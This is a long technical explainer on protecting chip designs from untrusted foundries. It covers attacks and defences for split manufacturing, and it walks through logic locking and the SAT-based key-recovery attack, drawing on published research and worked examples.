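Splitting a chip's manufacture between two foundries protects the design only if the first foundry can't work out the missing wires. It can often work out some of them, because layout software places connected gates close together. Researchers have used this to recover most of the missing wires in small test circuits, but only a few percent in very large ones. Some defences stop the known attacks from recovering any of the protected wires, with a modest loss of speed and power. Most of this secrecy is lost once the attacker has a finished chip.

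### Why a gate's position is a clue

Layout software tries to keep wires short, because short wires make a chip smaller and faster and save power. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, found that the median distance between connected gates was about 3 micrometres in each of five large industrial test circuits. The foundry that makes the transistors knows where every gate is, so it can guess that a loose wire probably leads somewhere nearby.

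Suppose the split cuts ten wires, each running from one gate's output to another's input. The foundry sees ten loose outputs and ten loose inputs, which it could pair in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If each input was connected to one of the two nearest outputs, at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways remain. The real number is probably lower, since many of those combinations use the same output twice.

Shortening the list of candidates for each cut wire isn't enough to recover the wiring of a large chip. With 500 cut wires, there are 500! possible pairings, a number with more than 1,100 digits. Patnaik and colleagues calculate that even if an attacker narrowed each wire to an average of 1.4 candidates, up to 1.4⁵⁰⁰ pairings, or about 10⁷³, would remain. The attacker therefore has to pick the right candidate for most of the wires.

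Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, measured how much the positions reveal. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;D) = H[X] - H[X|D]$$

Here $X$ records whether two gates are connected, $D$ is the distance between them, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one pair of gates in ten is connected, $H[X]$ is about 0.47 bits. The layout would leak all 0.47 bits if the connected pairs were exactly the closest tenth, and none if distance had nothing to do with connection. As the researchers shuffled more of the gates in a test circuit split after M1, the mutual information and the success of a known attack fell together, roughly in a straight line.

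### The proximity attack

Rajendran and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in 2013. As Perez and Pagliarini describe it, the attack applied to chips divided into blocks, with the wires between blocks hidden. The attacker picks an unconnected input on one block and lists the unconnected outputs on other blocks that could feed it. The attacker then removes any output that would create a loop, in which a signal feeds back into itself, because ordinary logic avoids loops. The attacker connects the nearest remaining output and moves on to the next input.

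This simple method restored an average of 96 percent of the hidden connections, but the test circuits were easy to attack. The largest had about 3,500 gates, and few wires ran between the blocks. Designers now often let the software place all the gates together, without blocks. When Wang and colleagues tried the proximity attack on circuits laid out this way, it found 42 percent of the connections in c7552, the same 3,500-gate circuit, and less than 1 percent in b18, which has about 94,000 gates.

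### The network-flow attack

Wang and colleagues developed a stronger attack that adds three physical hints to distance and the rule against loops:

- A gate can drive only a limited electrical load, so its output cannot feed too many inputs.
- A wire that stops at the split layer usually points towards its destination.
- A connection that would make a signal arrive too late for the chip's clock is probably wrong.

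The attack also models all the connections together as a network in which signals flow from outputs to inputs. The load limit sets each output's capacity. A standard algorithm then finds the complete set of connections with the shortest total distance.

For example, suppose two loose outputs, A and B, can each drive one input. Input x is 2 micrometres from A and 4 from B, while input y is 3 from A and 9 from B. An attacker who starts with x and always chooses the nearest output connects x to A. This leaves B for y, and the total distance is 11. The network-flow attack would connect x to B and y to A, for a total of 7. This second set of connections is more likely to be right if the layout software kept the total wire length short.

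According to Perez and Pagliarini, this attack recovered 93 percent of the connections in c7552 and 17 percent in b18. But it is much slower than the original because the computation required grows steeply with the number of loose wires.

### Attacks that learn from other chips

A foundry also has complete layouts from its other customers, and can use them to train a model that predicts missing wires. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model in 2018, a classifier that used the positions, wiring and sizes of gates. They attacked superblue1, a circuit with 847,000 gates, split after M6. According to Perez and Pagliarini, for 83 percent of the loose wires the classifier's list of candidates included the true partner, compared with 33 percent for an attack based on proximity. But the classifier's top candidate was correct only about 2 percent of the time.

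Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network to make the choice directly. For each loose input, they gave the network up to 31 candidates, with their distances, wire lengths, electrical loads and estimated delays, as well as small images of the wiring around each loose end at three scales. The network scored the candidates against each other and chose the best one. They trained it on nine circuits, used five to check the training, and tested it on 16 others.

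On the 14 circuits where both attacks finished, the neural network recovered 66 percent of the connections after a split at M3, compared with 59 percent for the older network-flow attack. The older attack did better on four of them. The neural network was also much faster, taking an average of 7 seconds per circuit, compared with almost 50 minutes for the network-flow attack.

Some parts of a chip are easy to recognise without any training. Memories repeat the same few cells in a regular pattern, so a foundry can identify them from the lower layers and guess much of the missing wiring. Perez and Pagliarini describe a defence that builds the memory's control circuits from ordinary gates in a less predictable arrangement. In 130-nanometre test chips, memories made this way ran as fast as conventional ones and used 25 percent less area and 12 percent less power. The savings came from tailoring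 the memory to its application, not from splitting the manufacture.

### How to measure success

The usual measure is the correct connection rate (CCR). Li and colleagues define it as the share of disconnected gate inputs that the attacker reconnects correctly:

$$\text{CCR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i x_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

A loose piece of wire may lead to several gate inputs, and $c_i$ is the number of inputs the $i$-th piece leads to. The value of $x_i$ is 1 if the attacker matches that piece correctly and 0 otherwise. If three loose pieces lead to one, one and four inputs, and the attacker matches only the last one correctly, the rate is 4/6, or 67 percent.

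Two other measures compare the recovered circuit's behaviour with the original's. The output error rate is the share of test inputs for which at least one output bit is wrong. The Hamming distance is the share of all output bits that are wrong. If one of a circuit's 32 output bits is always wrong and the rest are always right, the output error rate is 100 percent but the Hamming distance is only about 3 percent. A Hamming distance of 50 percent is best for the designer, because the recovered circuit's outputs are then no more accurate than random guesses.

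These results from Li and colleagues show the effect of the split layer and the circuit's size:

| Circuit | Split after | Loose input wires | Network-flow CCR | Neural network CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | M1 | 231 | 11% | 8% |
| c432 | M3 | 43 | 77% | 86% |
| c7552 | M1 | 2,008 | 12% | 11% |
| c7552 | M3 | 296 | 50% | 72% |
| b14 | M1 | 6,338 | Not finished | 9% |
| b14 | M3 | 2,117 | 30% | 30% |
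| b18 | M1 | 84,292 | Not finished | 5% |
| b18 | M3 | 32,719 | Not finished | 24% |

"Not finished" means the attack exceeded the limit of 100,000 seconds, more than a day. Both attacks do much worse after a split at M1 and tend to do worse on larger circuits. For superblue1, about nine times the size of b18, the best correct connection rate that Perez and Pagliarini report for a split after M2 is 5.5 percent.

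The results also depend heavily on the layouts. Patnaik and colleagues report that the network-flow attack recovered 98 percent of c7552's connections, averaged over splits after M3, M4 and M5. Li and colleagues got 50 percent after M3, so their average over the same three splits could be at most 83 percent. The two groups must have used different layouts or counted connections differently. Researchers have no common set of test circuits for split manufacturing, and Perez and Pagliarini consider its security "still under debate".

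An attacker who recovers most of the connections doesn't necessarily get a working chip. Across nine small circuits, the network-flow attack restored an average of 94 percent of the connections, but the recovered circuits gave a wrong output for 65 percent of test inputs. Nobody could sell chips like that, so splitting may stop overproduction even when it fails to keep most of the design secret. A partly correct netlist is more useful to someone who wants to study or sabotage the chip. If the design contains several copies of a block, for instance, recovering one copy may be enough to work out the others.

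### Moving gates and lifting wires

The most direct defence is to make distance less informative. Rajendran and colleagues suggested swapping the positions of some of the pins that connect blocks. In c7552, 49 swaps were enough to make half the output bits wrong, but the attacker still got 91 percent of the connections right. Wang and colleagues moved individual gates away from their natural positions, which helped even less.

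Sengupta and colleagues tried placing all the gates at random. This hides the connections very well, but it increased overheads such as area, power and wire length by up to 600 percent. They then developed methods with lower overheads. One assigns each gate a colour so that no two connected gates share a colour, then places all the gates of one colour together. A gate's nearest neighbours are then mostly gates it isn't connected to. Another method groups gates of the same type, since these seldom connect to each other. On average these methods cut the attack's success by a factor of 5.3 after a split at M1, but only 1.7 after M3. The benefit shrinks because the software still has to connect the gates it has moved apart, and with a higher split the foundry can see more of those wires.

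Designers can also lift wires above the split layer. Wang and colleagues combined this with detours and decoy wires. A more elaborate scheme, concerted wire lifting, starts by lifting wires from outputs that feed many gates, because an attacker's wrong guess about one such wire causes many errors. For short wires, the scheme adds a dummy connection beside the true one. Perez and Pagliarini report that concerted wire lifting reduced the correct connection rate to zero on both circuits they list.

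### Layouts that are wrong on purpose

Patnaik and colleagues swap randomly chosen connections in the netlist until the circuit gives a wrong output for almost every input. The layout software then places and wires this faulty circuit, so distances, loads and wire directions all reflect false connections. Finally, the designer restores the true connections in the upper metal, which only the trusted foundry makes. The network-flow attack recovered none of the swapped connections.

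| Defence | CCR | Wrong output bits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 7% | None |
| Moving selected gates | 92% | 15% | 0.6–8% more wire |
| Swapping block pins | 88% | 33% | Not reported |
| Detours and decoy wires | 72% | 29% | 2.9% more wire |
| Grouping gates by colour or type | 63–66% | Not reported | Higher than for a misleading layout |
| Concerted wire lifting (two circuits) | 0% | 26–46% | 8–17% more area, 9–13% more power |
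| Misleading layout | 0% | 40% | 11.5% more power, 10% more delay, no extra area |

The first two columns of figures are averages for up to nine small circuits, except in the row for concerted lifting. Patnaik and colleagues compiled the figures to show the advantages of the misleading layout, and took many of those for other defences from earlier papers, so small differences between rows mean little.

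A misleading layout adds less overhead on large circuits, where it increases power use by 3.5 percent and delay by 2.7 percent. The designer can also split the chip as high as the sixth metal layer (M6), which would remove much of the conflict between secrecy and cost.

There is less evidence that the defence works on large circuits. Patnaik and colleagues tested it on five, using an attack that only produces lists of candidates. The lists became longer for three circuits and slightly shorter for a fourth, and the attack failed to run on the fifth.

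The attacks in these tests were also designed for layouts that had not been altered to mislead an attacker. A foundry that knew about the defence would stop assuming that the nearest match was correct and might look for connections that no sensible designer would make. Patnaik and colleagues expect this to be hard because the swaps are random, but they call such attacks an open challenge. The zero in the table therefore applies only to one particular attack, and a better one might recover some of the wires.

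### Hiding connections between chiplets

Designers can also hide the wires between chiplets inside the interposer that joins them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) argues that the foundries making the chiplets then "cannot infer the complete system netlist". This may be too confident, because Rajendran and colleagues were most successful at recovering wires between blocks, and chiplets are also large blocks with relatively few wires between them. A foundry that makes all the chiplets might also recognise which contacts belong together.

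The paper's second proposal, an active interposer, is stronger. It contains transistors as well as wires, so a trusted plant could put some of the logic there, much as in the split-chip approach. An attacker cannot find those gates by matching loose wires, because they are on a different piece of silicon. However, the trusted plant must then be able to make transistors, and the logic it makes will be slower if its process is old.

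### When the attacker already has the netlist

Defences against theft try to keep the foundry from learning the circuit. *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing*, by Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues (2013), instead assumes that the foundry already has the complete netlist and wants to sabotage one particular gate. The foundry must still find that gate on the silicon.

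A chip is k-secure if, for each gate in the netlist, the attacker can't narrow the possible matches on the silicon to fewer than k gates. Li, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Split Manufacturing Framework for Trojan Prevention*, illustrate this with a circuit of five gates. Suppose it has one XOR gate, two AND gates and two OR gates, and the designer lifts every wire above the split. The foundry can match the netlist to the silicon in four ways, because it can't distinguish between the two AND gates or between the two OR gates. If it wants to sabotage a particular AND gate, it has a 50 percent chance of choosing the right one.

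The XOR gate has no such protection because there is only one. The designer can fix this by adding a dummy XOR gate and two dummy wires. Every gate then has at least one double, so the circuit is 2-secure. The dummy wires also make the lower layers more ambiguous, so the designer only needs to lift two of the real wires.

Higher levels of security are expensive. Perez and Pagliarini give these figures for c432, one of the smaller test circuits:

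| Method | k | Extra area | Extra wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting wires only | 48 | Not given | 477% |
| Lifting wires and adding dummies | 15 | 18% | 180–200% |
| Lifting wires and adding dummies | 25 | 58–60% | 295–305% |

The first row shows the most that lifting can achieve in this circuit, because every wire is already above the split. Sengupta and colleagues put the extra delay from Imeson's method at about 200 percent, so the chip would run at roughly a third of its normal speed. A designer might then do better to have an older, trusted factory make the whole chip. Protecting only selected gates, such as those that control access privileges, should add much less delay.

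A foundry can still sabotage a k-secure chip. It can guess which of the k candidates is the right one, with a 1 in k chance of success, or alter all of them. Altering all of them takes more space and gives inspectors more to find, so a larger k probably deters an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

Position can also undermine k-security. The definition covers gate types and connections, but the foundry also knows where each gate is. If two AND gates could be the target, and one is right next to the gates that the netlist connects to the target, that one is probably the target. Perez and Pagliarini note that Imeson and colleagues did not test their method against a proximity attack. Li, Yu and colleagues add a step that adjusts the layout to preserve the intended security.

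Other defences against theft may not stop this kind of saboteur either. Chen and colleagues showed that a foundry with the netlist could still insert trojans into a chip with swapped pins.

### What a finished chip gives away

In all these attacks, the foundry has only its own half of the chip. In 2018 Chen and Vemuri considered an attacker who also has a working chip, perhaps bought on the open market. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the attacker models the missing wires as a network of switches that could connect any loose output to any loose input. The attacker then uses a logic solver to find switch settings that make the model behave exactly like the real chip.

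The attack found a logically correct netlist for every circuit tested, including b18, without using distance, so hiding the wiring gave these circuits no protection against a thief. A later version also used distance to reduce the number of switches and was considerably faster.

A military chip is harder to obtain because it isn't on the market, although an enemy could capture one or bribe someone for it. An attacker with a finished chip could also take it apart and photograph the upper wiring. For stacked chips, Patnaik and colleagues therefore propose combining split manufacturing with camouflaging, which disguises parts of the chip so that their function is hard to identify even in good images.

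Timing can preserve some protection against sabotage. The foundry has to finish the transistors before the first working chip exists, so it can't use that chip to decide where to put a trojan in the same batch. But if the foundry obtains a chip from the first order, it can recover the circuit and add a targeted trojan to the second. The designer could prevent this by ordering all the transistor wafers at once and not releasing any chips until the last wafer has left the untrusted foundry. Or the designer could use a new layout for each order, but this requires new masks.

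A k-secure chip might withstand an attacker who can run a finished chip but not take it apart. Each way of matching the netlist to the silicon implies a different set of upper wires, but all of them produce the same logic, so the attacker can't tell from the chip's outputs which set is real. Chen and Vemuri's results support this, because for some circuits their attack found wiring that differed from the original but was logically equivalent. Such wiring is enough to copy the design, but it could lead a saboteur to the wrong gate. An attacker might still distinguish the candidates by measuring delays precisely, and almost certainly could by photographing the upper wiring.

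k-security suits a buyer who cares about integrity but not secrecy, because the netlist can be public. Until the untrusted foundry has delivered the wafers, the designer only has to hide which gate on the chip corresponds to which gate in the netlist. After that, the designer could also publish the upper wiring and let others compare the finished chip with the design. None of this would stop a foundry from weakening transistors at random.

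## How logic locking works and how the SAT attack finds the key

Logic locking needs only one foundry, which receives the complete locked layout. The designer loads the secret key after the chips are made. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker with the locked netlist and one working chip could usually find the key, often with a few hundred well-chosen queries or fewer. Later locks resist that attack, but the trade-off in many of them is that a chip with the wrong key works almost perfectly.

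### Key gates and the EPIC scheme

Most research on locking builds on EPIC (Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits), which Roy and colleagues proposed in 2008. EPIC inserts key gates on randomly chosen wires in the netlist. Each key gate takes two inputs, the original signal and one bit of the key. An XOR gate passes the signal unchanged when the key bit is 0 and inverts it when the key bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite.

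Suppose the original circuit computes a AND b. The designer puts one XOR key gate on the wire from a and another on the output:

$$y = ((a \text{ XOR } k_1) \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } k_2$$

With the key 00, both key gates pass their signals and the circuit computes a AND b as before. With the key 01, every output is wrong.

An attacker who saw only XOR and XNOR gates could guess that every XOR needs a 0 and every XNOR a 1. EPIC prevents this by adding inverters after some key gates and moving them around the netlist, so the attacker can no longer infer the key bit from the gate type. *Logic Locking*, a tutorial by Guin and Subramanyan (2019), describes a naive lock made of AND and OR gates. An AND gate passes its signal only if its key bit is 1, and an OR gate only if its key bit is 0, so anyone with the netlist can read the whole key from the gate types.

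The finished chip keeps its key in protected memory. *Keynote*, a survey of locking by Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, says that a key takes up a few hundred bits and that companies already sell memories that erase their contents when they detect tampering. The foundry never receives the key. It can still run extra wafers, but without the key the surplus chips give wrong outputs and a stolen copy of the netlist is useless.

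If every chip accepted the same key directly, one customer could leak it and the foundry could then unlock all its surplus chips. EPIC therefore uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. When a chip first powers up, it generates its own pair of keys. The foundry sends the chip's public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the locking key, signs the result and sends it back. The chip checks the signature, decrypts the locking key and unlocks itself. No other chip can decrypt the message, so the designer controls how many chips work, even if the foundry activates them.

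A foundry that discovered the locking key could not forge the designer's signature. But it could make new masks with the key wired into the circuit, so the scheme still depends on keeping the locking key secret.

### What the attacker has

Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the locked netlist and an oracle, which is an unlocked chip that gives the correct output for any input the attacker chooses. The foundry can recover the netlist from the layout. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) explains that the foundry can get an oracle by buying an unlocked chip on the market. Researchers also usually assume that the attacker cannot open the chip and read the key from its memory.

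Most chips also contain registers, which store results from one clock cycle to the next, so an output can depend on earlier inputs. The basic attacks avoid this problem by using the scan chain, a test feature that lets engineers set and read the registers. The attacker can then treat the logic between the registers as a circuit without memory.

Guin and Subramanyan describe a circuit that designers can use to block the reading of registers after activation. This makes the attack harder but may not prevent it. Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *IP Protection and Supply Chain Security through Logic Obfuscation*, report that attacks that follow a chip over several clock cycles have succeeded on large test circuits, although much more slowly. The oracle also doesn't have to be fully predictable. Ahmed and Shamsi study how to recover a key when some of the circuit's inputs are random and beyond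 the attacker's control.

The EPIC paper argued that an attacker would have to find a key that makes the locked circuit match the original on every possible input, and that this problem becomes intractable for long keys. *Circuit Obfuscation and Oracle-guided Attacks*, a 2017 survey by Shamsi, Li and colleagues, objects that the attacker does not face this problem. The attacker has no equation for the original circuit but can observe its outputs for chosen inputs, and a few of those outputs can be enough to find the key.

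### Reading out one key bit at a time

In 2012 Rajendran and colleagues published the first attack that used an oracle. The attacker looks for an input that carries a single key bit to the chip's output, whatever the other unknown bits are.

The small circuit above is easy to attack this way. If b is 0, the AND gate outputs 0 regardless of a and k₁, so y equals k₂. The oracle returns 0, so k₂ is 0. The attacker then sets a to 0 and b to 1, which makes y equal k₁. The oracle again returns 0, so k₁ is also 0. If a lock with 128 key bits allowed this for every bit, the attacker would need 128 queries instead of trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys. Engineers already have software that finds inputs to reveal a wire stuck at 0 or 1, and the attacker can use it to choose the queries because an unknown key bit behaves like such a wire.

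Rajendran and colleagues also proposed a defence, which was to place the key gates so that they interfere with each other. For example, the designer could lock the same AND gate like this:

$$y = (a \text{ XOR } k_1) \text{ AND } (b \text{ XOR } k_2)$$

To see k₁ at the output, the attacker has to make the other input of the AND gate equal 1, which requires knowing k₂. Finding k₂ likewise requires knowing k₁, so no input to the circuit reveals either bit separately. A designer can arrange the key gates so that as many pairs as possible interfere in this way.

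But an attacker who considers both bits together can still find them. With a and b both set to 1, the circuit outputs 1 only if both key bits are 0. The oracle returns 1, so this one query reveals the whole key. In a large circuit, nobody could do this reasoning by hand.

### The SAT attack

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, automated the reasoning with a SAT (satisfiability) solver. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Some formulas would take a solver impossibly long, but Guin and Subramanyan note that modern solvers regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables. Chip designers already use solvers to check their circuits, and a circuit is easy to turn into a formula because each gate adds only a few conditions.

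Let $C(X, K, Y)$ mean that the locked circuit gives output $Y$ for input $X$ and key $K$. The attack then works as follows:

1. Build two copies of the locked circuit that share the input $X$ but have separate keys, $K_1$ and $K_2$.
2. Ask the solver for an input and two keys that make the copies disagree:

$$C(X, K_1, Y_1) \wedge C(X, K_2, Y_2) \wedge (Y_1 \neq Y_2)$$

3. Apply that input to the oracle and record the correct output.
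4. Add the condition that both copies must give this output for this input. This rules out every key that gives a different one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solver proves that no input can make the copies disagree.
6. Ask the solver for any key that satisfies all the recorded conditions.

The input from step 2 is called a distinguishing input. At least one of the two keys must produce the wrong output for it, so every query eliminates at least one wrong key, and often many. The attacker never has to list the keys, because the solver's conditions determine which ones remain possible.

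The final key is certain to work, though it may not be the one the designer chose. By step 5, all the remaining keys produce the same output for any given input. The correct key is among them because it always matches the oracle, so any remaining key makes the circuit behave correctly. *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (2022) shows how more than one key can work, using the example of XOR key gates in a chain. With two on the same wire, the keys 00 and 11 both leave the signal unchanged.

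Random queries would not give the attacker this guarantee. Guin and Subramanyan point out that some inputs produce the same output for every key, so querying them reveals nothing about the key. The attacker also wouldn't know when to stop, because two keys could give the same outputs for every input tried so far and different outputs for the next.

The first example circuit, with one key gate on a and one on the output, shows the attack in full. Each key is written with k₁ first:

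| Input (a, b) | Oracle | Key 00 | Key 01 | Key 10 | Key 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the solver starts with the input (1, 1), on which keys 00 and 10 disagree. The oracle returns 1. Keys 10 and 01 both give 0, so the attack discards them. The remaining keys, 00 and 11, disagree on (0, 0). The oracle returns 0, which eliminates 11. Only 00 is left, so the solver can't find another disagreement and the attack ends after two queries.

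Trying the keys one by one would hardly be slower in this example. But if each query eliminated half of the remaining keys, as the first one did here, the attack would find a 128-bit key in 128 queries.

### What the first experiments found

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the attack on 441 circuits that they had locked with six published methods. They recovered the key for 418 of them, or 95 percent, and all six methods proved vulnerable. They also described a partial attack that can reveal some key bits when the full attack fails. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the attack needed no more than 250 queries for 90 percent of the circuits.

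The methods included the designs with interfering key gates, which do not stop a solver that considers all the key bits together. A few months earlier, *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015) had presented a related attack on camouflaged chips. An attacker can treat the disguised gates in these chips as unknown key bits. The SAT attack has since become the standard test for new locks.

The test circuits were small by modern standards, typically with thousands of gates, so the 95 percent figure may not hold for a large processor. However, the most resistant circuit, c2670, was a small one. Guin and Subramanyan report that it was harder to unlock than multipliers or a circuit for the DES encryption standard.

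The reason was a wide AND tree, a group of gates that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. With key gates on those inputs, most queries give 0 for almost every key, so they reveal very little. A tree with N inputs has 2ᴺ possible keys. Each distinguishing input rules out only one key until the solver happens on the right input, so the attack needs on average about half as many distinguishing inputs as there are keys. This accidental resistance gave designers an idea for a defence.

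### Making each query harder to solve

According to *Late Breaking Results* (2024), most defences against the SAT attack either make the attacker ask more questions or make each question harder for the solver to find.

A designer can make the problem harder for the solver by replacing gates with lookup tables, small memories that can imitate any gate and whose contents serve as the key. Small tables don't help much, however, even when the key is long, so key length is a poor measure of a lock's strength. In their 2017 survey, Shamsi and colleagues replaced 32 gates in the test circuit c432 with six-input tables. Each table stores 64 bits, so the key had 2,048 bits, yet the attack found it in 257 queries and less than three seconds.

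Larger blocks of programmable logic can be much stronger, because each query may reveal only one entry in an enormous table. But according to the survey, programmable logic on average takes up 30 times the area of ordinary gates, uses 10 times the power and has three to four times the delay. A designer could limit this overhead by using programmable logic only for a critical part, such as the circuit that decodes a processor's instructions.

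Another approach adds feedback loops to the circuit, which the correct key breaks. Its inventors called these locks "SAT-unresolvable" because the existing attack assumed circuits without loops. *CycSAT*, by Zhou, Jiang and Kong, showed in 2017 that a modified SAT attack could break them. The attack first works out which keys leave no loops, adds the condition that the key must be one of these, and then runs the ordinary SAT attack. The paper also noted that an unnecessary sorting step made the published attack software run forever on circuits with loops, so a failed test would have looked like evidence of security. Later researchers found that very dense loops can still hinder the improved attack.

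### Making each query reveal almost nothing

The other group of defences deliberately reproduces what happened by accident in c2670. These locks use a point function, which outputs 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. A wrong key then corrupts the output for so few inputs that most queries can't expose it.

In SARLock, from 2016, a comparator checks whether the chip's input matches the key and inverts the output if it does. An extra circuit prevents the inversion when the key is correct. Each wrong key therefore produces a wrong output only for the input equal to that key, so each query can eliminate at most one key. For an n-bit key, the attack needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. That is seven for three bits, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion queries per second. The lock is small even at 64 bits, where Chakraborty and colleagues count fewer than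 200 two-input gates.

Anti-SAT, from the same year, uses two blocks that compute opposite functions, $g$ and its negation. Each block combines the same n-bit input $X$ with its own half of the key:

$$Y = g(X \oplus K_1) \wedge \overline{g(X \oplus K_2)}$$

Here $\oplus$ means bitwise XOR, and the bar means negation. The circuit inverts its normal output whenever $Y$ is 1. If the two halves of the key are equal, the two blocks always give opposite outputs and $Y$ stays 0, so any such key is correct. If the halves differ, $Y$ is 1 for some inputs.

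The number of queries depends on $p$, the number of inputs for which $g$ outputs 1. There are $2^{2n} - 2^n$ wrong keys, and one query can eliminate at most $p(2^n - p)$ of them, so the attack needs at least

$$\frac{2^{2n} - 2^n}{p(2^n - p)}$$

queries. If $g$ is a plain AND of all its inputs, $p$ is 1 and the formula gives exactly $2^n$. Anti-SAT needs twice as many key bits as SARLock for about the same resistance, but the designer can adjust it by choosing a different $g$.

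### Why fewer errors mean more queries

These locks resist the SAT attack because a wrong key causes very few wrong outputs, but this is also their main weakness. A chip with a 64-bit SARLock and the wrong key gives a wrong output for only one of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. If it processed a billion random inputs per second, it would probably run for centuries before making a mistake. A foundry could therefore load any key into its surplus chips and sell them.

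*Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) derives a trade-off that applies to every lock. Imagine a table with one row for each input and one column for each wrong key, and mark every cell where that key gives a wrong output. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of cells with a mark. Averaged over the columns, $\varepsilon$ is how often a wrong key spoils the output. Averaged over the rows, it is also the share of wrong keys that one query can expose. If an average query removes at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the wrong keys, the number of queries $\lambda$ needed to remove all of them must satisfy

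$$\lambda \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

In the two-bit example, 8 of the 12 cells have a mark, so $\varepsilon$ is 2/3 and the attack needs at least 1.5 queries, rounded up to two. For SARLock, $\varepsilon$ is about $1/2^n$, so the attack needs about $2^n$ queries. The bound holds only on average, since a solver could need fewer queries if it happens to pick inputs that rule out more wrong keys than average.

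This shows that a lock with rare errors needs many queries. It doesn't yet show that a lock with frequent errors needs few, but a short calculation does. A key that is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs survives $N$ random queries with probability $(1-e)^N$. There are at most $2^n$ keys, so the expected number of such survivors is at most

$$2^n (1-e)^N$$

If every wrong key in a 128-bit lock gives the wrong output for half of all inputs, the chance that any wrong key survives 138 random queries is less than one in a thousand.

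This conflicts with the goal of earlier designers, who wanted wrong keys to fail often. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a method that places key gates where they affect the output most, to make half of the output bits wrong. That gives a thief the least useful chip, but it also makes wrong keys easy to expose. If every wrong key fails often, a lock can resist an attacker with an oracle only if the solver has great difficulty finding a key that fits the oracle's answers. The lookup tables and feedback loops are meant to create that difficulty.

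### Approximate attacks

The designers of point-function locks knew about the low error rate, so they proposed adding an older lock with ordinary key gates. Most wrong keys then often corrupt the output, because they have wrong bits in the older lock. But eliminating the keys that are wrong only in the point function still takes about 2ⁿ queries, where n is now the number of key bits in the SARLock part. The combination therefore seems to avoid the trade-off, with both a high average error rate and a huge number of queries.

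An attacker can get around this by accepting a key that is almost right. After 10,000 random queries, the chance that any 128-bit key with an error rate of 1 percent or more still matches all the answers is less than one in 100,000. The key the solver finds will therefore almost certainly have an error rate below 1 percent, and more queries reduce the rate further.

In outline, AppSAT, published in 2017, runs the SAT attack for a while, takes a key that fits the answers so far, and compares its outputs with the oracle's on random inputs. If they match well enough, it stops, even though the solver could still find distinguishing inputs. By then it has usually solved the older lock, and only the rare errors of the point function remain.

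Double DIP, from the same period, changes the query so that the solver must find an input on which two different keys give one output and another two give a different output. Whatever the oracle returns, the query eliminates at least two keys. SARLock's own distinguishing inputs each rule out only one wrong key, so the solver has to use inputs that test the older lock. According to Shamsi and colleagues, these attacks remove the older lock from such combinations within minutes.

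*SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions* describes how to get an exactly correct circuit when a design combines an older lock with a point function. The attacker flips individual key bits to find out which lock each one belongs to, then solves the older lock with the SAT attack. For the point function, the attacker adds a small circuit that corrects the output on the few inputs where the chosen key fails, and so doesn't need the correct key.

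Some designers have tried to make the remaining errors more frequent. *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2019) modifies Anti-SAT so that many wrong keys fail on more than one input, but the keys that cause the most errors are a very small share of all keys. Increasing that share also reduces how often those keys fail, so the researchers recommend a compromise between the two.

Others try to make the rare errors matter more. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a variant called Strong Anti-SAT, which makes more of the wrong keys fail on inputs the designer considers critical. This could help protect a chip whose purpose depends on a few particular inputs, such as one that checks a launch code, because even a key with a tiny error rate might be useless to a thief. For most products, though, a surplus chip that fails once in several centuries works as well as a genuine one.

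## Whether logic locking protects against the factory itself

The SAT attack uses only the locked netlist and a working chip, but a foundry can also search the layout for traces of the lock, make altered versions of the chip, and examine a finished chip in a laboratory. Locking can still hinder a lone employee or a thief who intercepts the layout, but no published lock seems able to withstand a foundry that uses all these methods. Leaving the sensitive logic out of the layout protects it better, especially before anyone activates the first chips.

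### What the foundry knows, and when

*A Cross-Layer Framework for Cost-Effective Intellectual Property (IP) Protection* (Koushanfar, Rajendran and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who have a working chip, those who have the locked netlist, and those who have both.

A foundry always has the netlist, but whether it also has a working chip to use as an oracle depends on timing, as in split manufacturing. No activated chip exists while the foundry is making the first batch. A foundry that only wants to sell surplus chips can wait until activated ones are on the market, but one that wants to put a targeted trojan in the first batch has to understand the circuit from the netlist alone. Attacks that need no oracle are therefore the more serious threat to a buyer who fears sabotage.

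### Finding the lock and removing it

An attacker who can remove the locking circuit does not need the key. In SARLock, the circuit that compares the input with the key is separate from the original design and only inverts the design's output at the end. An attacker can find this circuit in the netlist and cut it out.

Anti-SAT is harder to spot, but Azar, Kamali and colleagues, in *Threats on Logic Locking*, describe an attack that finds it by calculating how often each signal is 1. The skew of a signal $x$ is

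$$s = \Pr[x=1] - 0.5$$

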